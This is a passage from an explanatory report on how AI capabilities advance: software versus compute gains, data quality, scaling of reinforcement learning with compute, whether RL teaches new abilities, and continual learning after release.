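Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of this effect in practice depends on how a company measures its progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. By extending the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. It concludes that software improved by a factor of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

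The company could instead train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. Measured this way, software has improved by a factor of only 2.5, because the test leaves out whatever the new methods gain from the larger run.

Effective compute rose tenfold, but the split between compute and software depends on which is counted first. If the extra compute is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 3 and software for the remaining 3.3, which gives software 52 percent of the credit. If software is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 2.5, or 40 percent of the credit. Compute then accounts for the remaining factor of 4, because tripling the training run is worth more with the better methods. Both calculations are correct, but the smaller software figure is the one that measures how fast software would improve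 if compute were held constant.

Davidson thinks the difference is usually small, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, and compute grows only modestly in that time. Comparisons with a method from many years ago inflate the gain much more. In another of his invented examples, mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. His argument is convincing for yearly comparisons inside one company, but it doesn't justify the estimates that cover 2012 to 2023. It also depends on a guess about which methods companies compare, and he asks them to publish both calculations.

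### Better data

Software progress includes improvements in data, and these may be larger than improvements in algorithms. Beren Millidge made this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained models on nearly raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add machine-written text and choose a mixture that suits the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge credits algorithms with making RL work, but adds that RL also needed base models good enough to succeed sometimes.

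Patel and Han (2026) ran the best experiment on this question in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

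Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but that is truer of test scores than of compute. If the compute savings multiplied, making both changes would reduce the compute needed 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the Gundlach experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

The ratio of 12 to 3.7 may be quite different at the frontier, because the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected training text, while a large one can learn from worse text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. As for recipes, Patel and Han note that much research on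 model design serves to keep huge runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

Using other researchers' studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from better data was at most about threefold. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look because they use different measures. Text chosen for its educational value can raise a model's exam scores a lot without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

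Patel goes further in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that models have barely improved in sample efficiency and get better mainly because developers keep adding data for more tasks. He treats RL as a way of making data, because it uses compute to find successful rollouts for the model to learn from. To get models to succeed some of the time, companies hire experts in each field to write examples and grading criteria. This is necessary even for skills as narrow as producing a polished Word document.

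Part of Patel's case follows from the Chinchilla formula. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between model size and data, the published constants make the loss added by limited model size about 0.82 times the loss added by limited data. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so its loss from limited data could rise to 1.82 times the old value without raising the total. It could therefore train on about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to ten. People learn from thousands of times less text than models do, so larger models of the present kind could not close the gap. This supports his claim that models depend on data, but it doesn't show how much of their recent improvement came from data.

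Patel was less certain in a list of open questions on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that data was "arguably the main way" models had improved, but he didn't know whether the recent leap in coding agents came from adding more RL environments or from something more specific.

### What quick catch-up shows

Patel also argues that followers, including developers of open-weight models, get close to the leaders within months. He says they can copy data by distilling a leader's public model, but they cannot copy its training tricks that way. If secret tricks were driving progress, followers should find it harder to keep up.

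Distillation copies a model's abilities regardless of how the model gained them. Suppose a leader discovers a much better network design and keeps it secret. Its model will write better answers, and a follower can catch up quickly by training on them, without learning anything about the design. The follower could also catch up quickly if the leader's gain had come from using ten times the compute. Quick catch-up is therefore weak evidence about where the leader's gains came from, though it is good evidence that followers can copy results cheaply.

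Followers can also catch up because they know which methods have worked for the leader and can learn from published papers. Software progress also reduces the training compute needed to match earlier frontier models. Ho uses this to explain how DeepSeek got close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute, though he thinks distillation may also have helped. A follower may also have matched the leader only on public benchmarks.

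A fairer test would compare followers that had access to the leader's outputs with followers that did not. If the second group fell far behind, copying would explain much of the catch-up. To learn what caused the leader's own gain, researchers would still need experiments like Patel and Han's, but at much larger scale and with RL included.

Data is also a weak alternative to compute as an explanation for past progress, because developers increasingly use compute to produce data. DistilBERT, a small language model made by distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, but this apparent 30-fold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Compute estimates generally leave out both teacher training and the generation of synthetic text, so the resulting gains are counted as software progress.

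### Experiments and final runs

Companies also use compute to find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. This estimate is the clearest public evidence of how a leading laboratory divides its compute, but companies rarely publish the split, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI is typical.

Experiments need so many chips because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also understate an innovation's value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear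 only later.

Josephson concludes that access to large-scale compute is a major research advantage. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress did not slow as frontier runs became so large that only a few companies could afford them. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers can get. Both points are reasonable. Researchers seem to need tests that are large by ordinary standards, but not a full frontier run for every idea.

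DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with limited hardware. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and the 2.8 million hours do not include the experiments that came before the final run.

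## Whether reinforcement learning improves predictably with compute

Amodei says reinforcement learning improves with compute just as pretraining did. If so, developers can use more compute to improve models through experience, much as they did with pretraining, and the first two camps are both partly right. Researchers have now published enough large experiments to check the claim, and the results support a weaker version of it.

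### One step of training

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts with a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes a group of rollouts, say 16, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

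If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct rollouts slightly more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones slightly less probable. A cap on the change prevents one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The updated model then tries more problems.

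When all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

Generating rollouts takes a large part of the hardware used for RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 64 chips to generate rollouts and 16 to train on them. Generation needed more chips, even though training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, attributes 43.8 percent of the cost of RL for its larger model to rollouts, 43.5 percent to training and 12.7 percent to grading.

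### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them. The score R followed an S-shaped curve in RL compute C:

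R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The table uses illustrative values: R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

| RL compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
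| 5,000 GPU-hours | 45.5% | |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 58.2% | 12.7 points |
| 500,000 GPU-hours | 60.7% | 2.5 points |

After 500,000 GPU-hours, all the computers in the world could add only another 0.3 points.

The real curves were steeper. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900. On that curve, the model makes 20 percent of the possible gain by about 4,800 GPU-hours and 80 percent by about 24,700, so most of the improvement comes within a fivefold increase in compute. The model reaches nearly 98 percent by 100,000 GPU-hours, and continuing to a million would add at most 1.4 points, whatever the starting score.

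They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores stayed close to the forecast. That is a good result for a field that had no accepted way of making such forecasts, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, or a little under a threefold increase for a larger model. The predicted ceiling also depended heavily on the choice of formula. When the researchers fitted a power law to the same points, the ceiling was 100 percent, but it fell to 74 percent when they dropped more of the early points. The S-curve gave 64.5 percent both times.

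Not every recipe scales this well. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts ran past the length limit. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised one recipe's performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Small batches of problems gave better results early in training but worse results later, so a laboratory that chose its methods from short runs could easily pick the wrong ones. Khatri and colleagues connect this reversal to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

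### What raises the ceiling

The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems. A developer that changes either gets a new curve. These are some of the fits:

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same model, longer rollouts | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
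| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the RL compute. This strongly supports the case for larger pretraining runs, because it suggests that the base model limits how much a system can learn from experience. However, the two models probably differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute.

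Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, isolated the effect of pretraining on RL better by using chess. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL.

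For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the compute budget to give to RL rather than pretraining rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. With little compute, the model played too badly for RL to help much. Once it was competent, further pretraining brought smaller gains, so more of the compute belonged in RL. These results favor pretraining on a small budget, but the case for learning from experience gets stronger as the budget grows.

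Shen and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and found that more pretraining led to faster improvement under RL. But the largest pretraining budget in their main chess sweep was about 150,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Most of their RL runs also stopped before performance leveled off, so they could estimate the rate of improvement but not its limit. Their results therefore don't justify applying the 32 percent figure to a frontier model.

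Adding new training tasks is another way to keep performance from leveling off as compute grows. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to expand the training data for agents: adding environments (the software settings in which an agent works), adding tasks within those environments, and generating more rollouts on the same tasks. Performance rose fastest with the number of environments and slowest with the number of rollouts. Dividing the budget accordingly made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of adding rollouts. This is consistent with the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found, since they scaled compute by training repeatedly on the same mathematics problems. Returns to RL compute therefore depend on a supply of environments, which developers have to build or buy.

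### Dividing the rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to use a fixed number of rollouts, C:

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of times the model updates its parameters. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

With a small compute budget, small groups of rollouts worked best because the model could update more often. The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. The researchers tried groups of up to 2,048 rollouts, but groups of 512 gave better results. They expected a limit because more attempts at the same problems cannot make up for a lack of new problems. The number of problems per batch mattered much less, within a moderate range.

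Large groups of rollouts made the model more consistent on easier problems, which the base model already solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, and helped it find a first success on hard problems, which it almost never solved. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 8 has only a 7.7 percent chance of including a success, so the model usually learns nothing from it. A group of 512 has a 99.4 percent chance. Some RL compute therefore goes to search, and some rollouts that look wasted are needed to find the one worth learning from.

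### Agents trained from scratch

Language models begin RL with a great deal of human knowledge from pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies agents trained from scratch in two video games, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival and exploration game Craftax.

Average game scores were hard to predict, so the researchers used Elo ratings. The games are single-player, so they compared two agents on the same 1,024 test levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At those rates, an agent with ten times the compute of another should win about 80 percent of levels in Starpilot and 78 percent in Craftax.

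The researchers fitted these lines to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended them to 10¹⁹. The largest runs fell about 80 points short of the forecast in both games, so the hundredfold increase in compute brought roughly four-fifths of the predicted gain. The forecast was fairly accurate, and this was a harder test than the doubling in the language-model study. The Craftax agent reached 54.0 percent of the maximum score, compared with a previous best of 20.6 percent, but it trained on 135 billion frames of the game, while the earlier agent trained on 4 billion.

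Elo can make progress look steadier than it is. An agent that beats its predecessor by one point on every level gets the same rating as one that doubles its predecessor's score. Steady Elo gains therefore don't rule out a ceiling like the one in the mathematics experiments.

In Craftax, the trend also broke down over part of its range. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then gave this up for the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. Replacing one skill with another would need little extra capacity, so the smaller model would have benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to every environment. There is good reason to expect more surprises from RL than from pretraining, because an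 agent's behaviour changes the data it sees next, while the text used in pretraining stays the same.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks the returns from adding compute to reinforcement learning (RL) are too small for scaling to continue for long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he compares RL compute with inference compute, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

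On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score about half as much, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times.

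The rounded scores give a somewhat smaller number than Ord's 10,000. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart, which covers both o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,400 times the compute. Ord's figure is a rough but fair reading of these charts.

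Ord checked the pattern by comparing models at different reasoning lengths. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit the pattern if OpenAI had again used ten times as much RL compute. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence for the pattern.

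Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to increase about a millionfold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations. Two earlier studies suggest that matching this step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, and RL requires twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain.

Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, even for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, while pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

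He argues that RL mostly lets models make use of longer reasoning. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 did somewhat better, but most of its advantage came from being able to use about 30 times as many tokens.

### How much RL developers use

RL was still a bargain at first, because developers had used so little of it. If o1's RL added 1 percent to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10 percent, then ten times more RL raised the total cost by only about 9 percent. Public figures on RL's share are scarce:

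| Model | RL compute or cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining compute | Based on 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, as Khatri and colleagues report |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 | 1%, then 10%, of pretraining compute | Ord's illustration, not a measurement |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining compute | Ord's reading of a chart from xAI's launch video |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | Stated in *MiMo-V2.6*; a cost, not a share |

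Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, since (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in RL compute after GPT-5 that would add little to the total. A further millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size and using about five years of the world's electricity.

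### Paying once and paying on every use

Ord stresses that a developer pays for a model's training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If a capability needs 30 times as much reasoning, each use costs about 30 times as much. Having more customers lowers the training cost per use, but not the inference cost.

His rule that ten times more RL equals three times more inference makes it possible to compare the two. Call the present cost of RL T, and the cost of all the inference customers will use over the model's life I. Ten times more RL adds 9T, and three times more reasoning adds 2I. RL is cheaper when

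9T < 2I, or I > 4.5T

Suppose customers will use $200 million of inference, so tripling the reasoning would add $400 million. If RL has cost $1 million so far, increasing it tenfold would add $9 million, which is much cheaper. If RL has already cost $100 million, the tenfold increase would add $900 million, and longer reasoning is cheaper. But for a very popular model with $1 billion of inference, longer reasoning would add $2 billion, which is more than the $900 million for RL.

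So RL can remain worthwhile after it costs as much as pretraining, if enough people use the model. This makes Ord's cut-off less definite than he suggests, especially since he says that frontier developers already spend more on running models than on training them. But heavy use probably justifies only one or two more tenfold increases in RL, because each increase also multiplies by ten the inference needed to justify the next.

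### The replies

The main reply to Ord's argument is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts much of the argument, including that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often costs less than more RL. It adds that RL lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference, though largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs.

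Epoch AI disagrees that the cost will stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that, for AI in general, the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that these estimates rely on benchmarks, where cheap distilled models tend to look better than they are.

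This is a good answer for a company that can wait a year, but it matters less for the frontier because each new capability would still be expensive when it first appeared. A developer using AI to speed up its own research would pay the full cost.

Epoch AI also objects that the RL data consist of only a few points, on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord uses a version of the o1 chart that marks relative compute, so the missing numbers are a weaker objection than the shortage of points. A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points out that the best recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget.

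Recent experiments support each side on a different point. They confirm that adding rollouts soon yields very little if the model and tasks stay the same. Once an S-curve flattens, it gives smaller gains than Ord's straight line, which he himself takes to be the middle of an S-curve. But the chess and agent experiments suggest that better base models and new environments can restart progress. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes how OpenAI's early models improved on one kind of mathematics and is not a constant.

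Xiaomi reports that scores on a coding test rose as it spent $2.6 million on RL, so at least one developer was still getting gains at modest cost in 2026. Training curves from closed frontier models would be better evidence, but developers usually keep them confidential.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have also long disputed whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. They test this with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@1024, because the original model would already find the solution within 1,024 attempts.

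In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model after RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. The models had become more reliable but had lost some rarer ways of solving problems. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the original Qwen model seldom succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent.

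The researchers also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after RL. The average number of different strategies in 16 attempts at a problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had not used in any of its 16 attempts. On one programming problem, the original always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have used binary search.

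The chess experiments had similarly mixed results. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves the model already tended to make. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

Even if RL only made models more reliable, it could save a lot of inference compute. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, plus some way to recognise it, while a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time needs two. RL then replaces computation on every use with computation the developer does once, during training, which is the opposite of the effect that worries Ord.

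The gains were much less predictable outside the subject the models were trained on. On some other tasks, training on the same mathematics problems raised the score of one model, Qwen or Gemma, and lowered the other's. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found that how reliably fitted curves forecast results depended on the training mixture and the subject tested. Amodei expects broad RL to generalise as broad pretraining did, and a much wider range of training tasks might produce that result. For now, a developer can forecast fairly well how more RL will improve a model on the kind of problem used in training, but has to measure the effect on other kinds.

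## Whether models can keep learning after release

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve from its own attempts, but this normally stops at release, when the developer freezes its parameters. A human employee is usually much more useful after a year in a job than in the first week. Many researchers think the lack of similar improvement in language models is a major obstacle to general-purpose AI.

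### Why developers freeze the parameters

A neural network stores its facts and skills across shared parameters, so training on something new also changes parameters that older skills depend on, and those skills can suddenly get much worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

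Training a network on a new example can make it wrong on an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned from an old example that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and its weights are (1, 1). A new example shows that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now gives 4 on the old example. The weights (3, −1) would fit both examples, but training on the new one alone does not lead to them.

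Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but this uses compute on things the model already knew. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, reports that the usual practice for large amounts of new data has been to discard the network and train another from scratch.

Developers would have reasons to freeze a model even if forgetting were no longer a problem. If every conversation changed the parameters, hostile users could teach the model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests done before release may not be valid once the model has changed.

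### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting old skills, a network that trains for long enough can get worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues tested for this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They paired 1,000 kinds of object to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. Between tasks, they reset only the connections to the final output. The tasks did not get harder over time, and the researchers never retested old pairs, so a falling score had to mean the network was learning less well.

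The network got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse at some settings. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported a fall from 89 to 77 percent, so the error rate roughly doubled.

Another experiment trained a network on photographs of 100 kinds of object, adding five kinds at a time. The network kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting was not the issue here either. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The older network's earlier training gave it an advantage up to about 40 kinds. After that it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

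The effect was strongest in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot shaped like an ant learned to walk using PPO, a widely used method. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The robot's changing behaviour kept altering the data it trained on, even though its surroundings stayed the same.

In these networks, many units (artificial neurons) had stopped responding to almost all inputs, and others had become near-copies of one another. A network starts with varied random weights, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety.

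### Continual backpropagation

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. After each step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the weights of its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units hardly use its output. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement has no immediate effect on what the network does. Its score would then be zero as well, so the algorithm protects it for a set number of steps while it learns something useful.

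In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, continual backpropagation replaced only 0.001% of the units per step, or about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity completely. On the ImageNet tasks, the algorithm beat every other method the group tried. The ant with constant friction kept improving for all 50 million steps when the researchers combined the algorithm with a small penalty on large weights.

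That penalty is a standard technique called L2 regularisation, so part of the remedy already existed. Used alone, it kept the network learning for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Some other popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

It is not clear how much of this applies to frontier models. The networks were tiny by comparison, and Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. In another experiment, with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues also note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. A developer that updates a model ten times may therefore never encounter it.

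Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, since the algorithm leaves heavily used units alone, but the experiments above were designed to exclude forgetting, so they cannot confirm his claim.

Later work, such as *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh, 2025), addresses both problems together. It reports a method that needs less computation and matches or beats the best existing ones on the ImageNet tasks, both at learning new pairs and at remembering old ones. The best practical example is *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which studies data from the engineering company Bosch. Over five years Bosch introduced 25 product configurations, and its machines produced too much sensor data to keep. Continual learning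 methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. Continual learning already looks useful for narrow prediction, where someone has defined the task and the data come with the right answers attached.

### Four routes for language models

A language model can use new information in several ways after release, and most of them do not change its parameters.

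| Route | What persists | Main cost | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing after the session | Memory and inference compute for every token kept | Fast learning of new rules within a session |
| Written memory | Notes and files | Writing, finding and rereading them | Week-long engineering projects |
| Periodic retraining | New parameters, usually for all users | Training compute, selecting data, fresh safety tests | Standard practice for updates, with little public data on learning from use |
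| Direct parameter updates | Changed parameters, for one user or for all | Training during use, risk of forgetting | Gains on single tasks, mostly with small models |

**The context window** is the text a model can take into account at once. A model can learn a new notation or a user's preferences from a few examples there. Patel points out in his list of open questions for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this kind of learning takes remarkably little data but a lot of memory. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its parameters hold only 0.075 bits for each token of pretraining text, about 35 million times less. A million-token conversation would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model.

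Models have become more reliable at using long contexts. According to OpenAI figures reported by the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a test of retrieving details from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent on texts of up to a million. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would hold what a person hears and reads in about 47 eight-hour working days, but not in a year.

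Software around a model can save written notes and give them back to the model later. The notes last indefinitely, and people can read and correct them, unlike the model's parameters. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Notes can still support long projects. NVIDIA built an agent system called AVO that saves earlier code, test results and reasoning, and has a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. AVO worked for seven days on the software that runs one of the main calculations in a language model. It tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions, the best of which was up to 10.5 percent faster than a leading alternative. It then adapted the result to a related calculation in about 30 minutes. This looks a lot like building on experience, although NVIDIA did not test how much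 the saved notes contributed.

**Periodic retraining.** A developer can collect records of use, select the good ones and train the next version on them. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so training on everything a model wrote would quadruple the compute spent per token. Knowing which work was good is a larger difficulty, because most users never say. Patel imagines companies hiring an AI instance for a month's trial and sending its developer an evaluation. He thinks this could eventually be the only way to keep improving models, once they have learned all they can from artificial training environments.

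**Direct parameter updates.** The most popular cheap method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 table, it has about 67 million entries. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. A company could keep a separate B and A for each customer. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small adjustments but cannot handle larger changes in skill.

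Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen model. The memory network changes its weights during use whenever its predictions are badly wrong. A later Google proposal, Nested Learning, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, to keep new information from overwriting old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks but had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to prepare the data, whereas an employee works out what there is to learn.

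Updating a model's parameters for a single problem has worked well. In test-time training, the system trains briefly on the few examples that come with a puzzle before answering it. Entrants in a 2024 competition used this method to score 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which most methods had done poorly for five years. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concludes that such systems can outperform pretrained models. But the training applies to one puzzle at a time and does not build a lasting skill.

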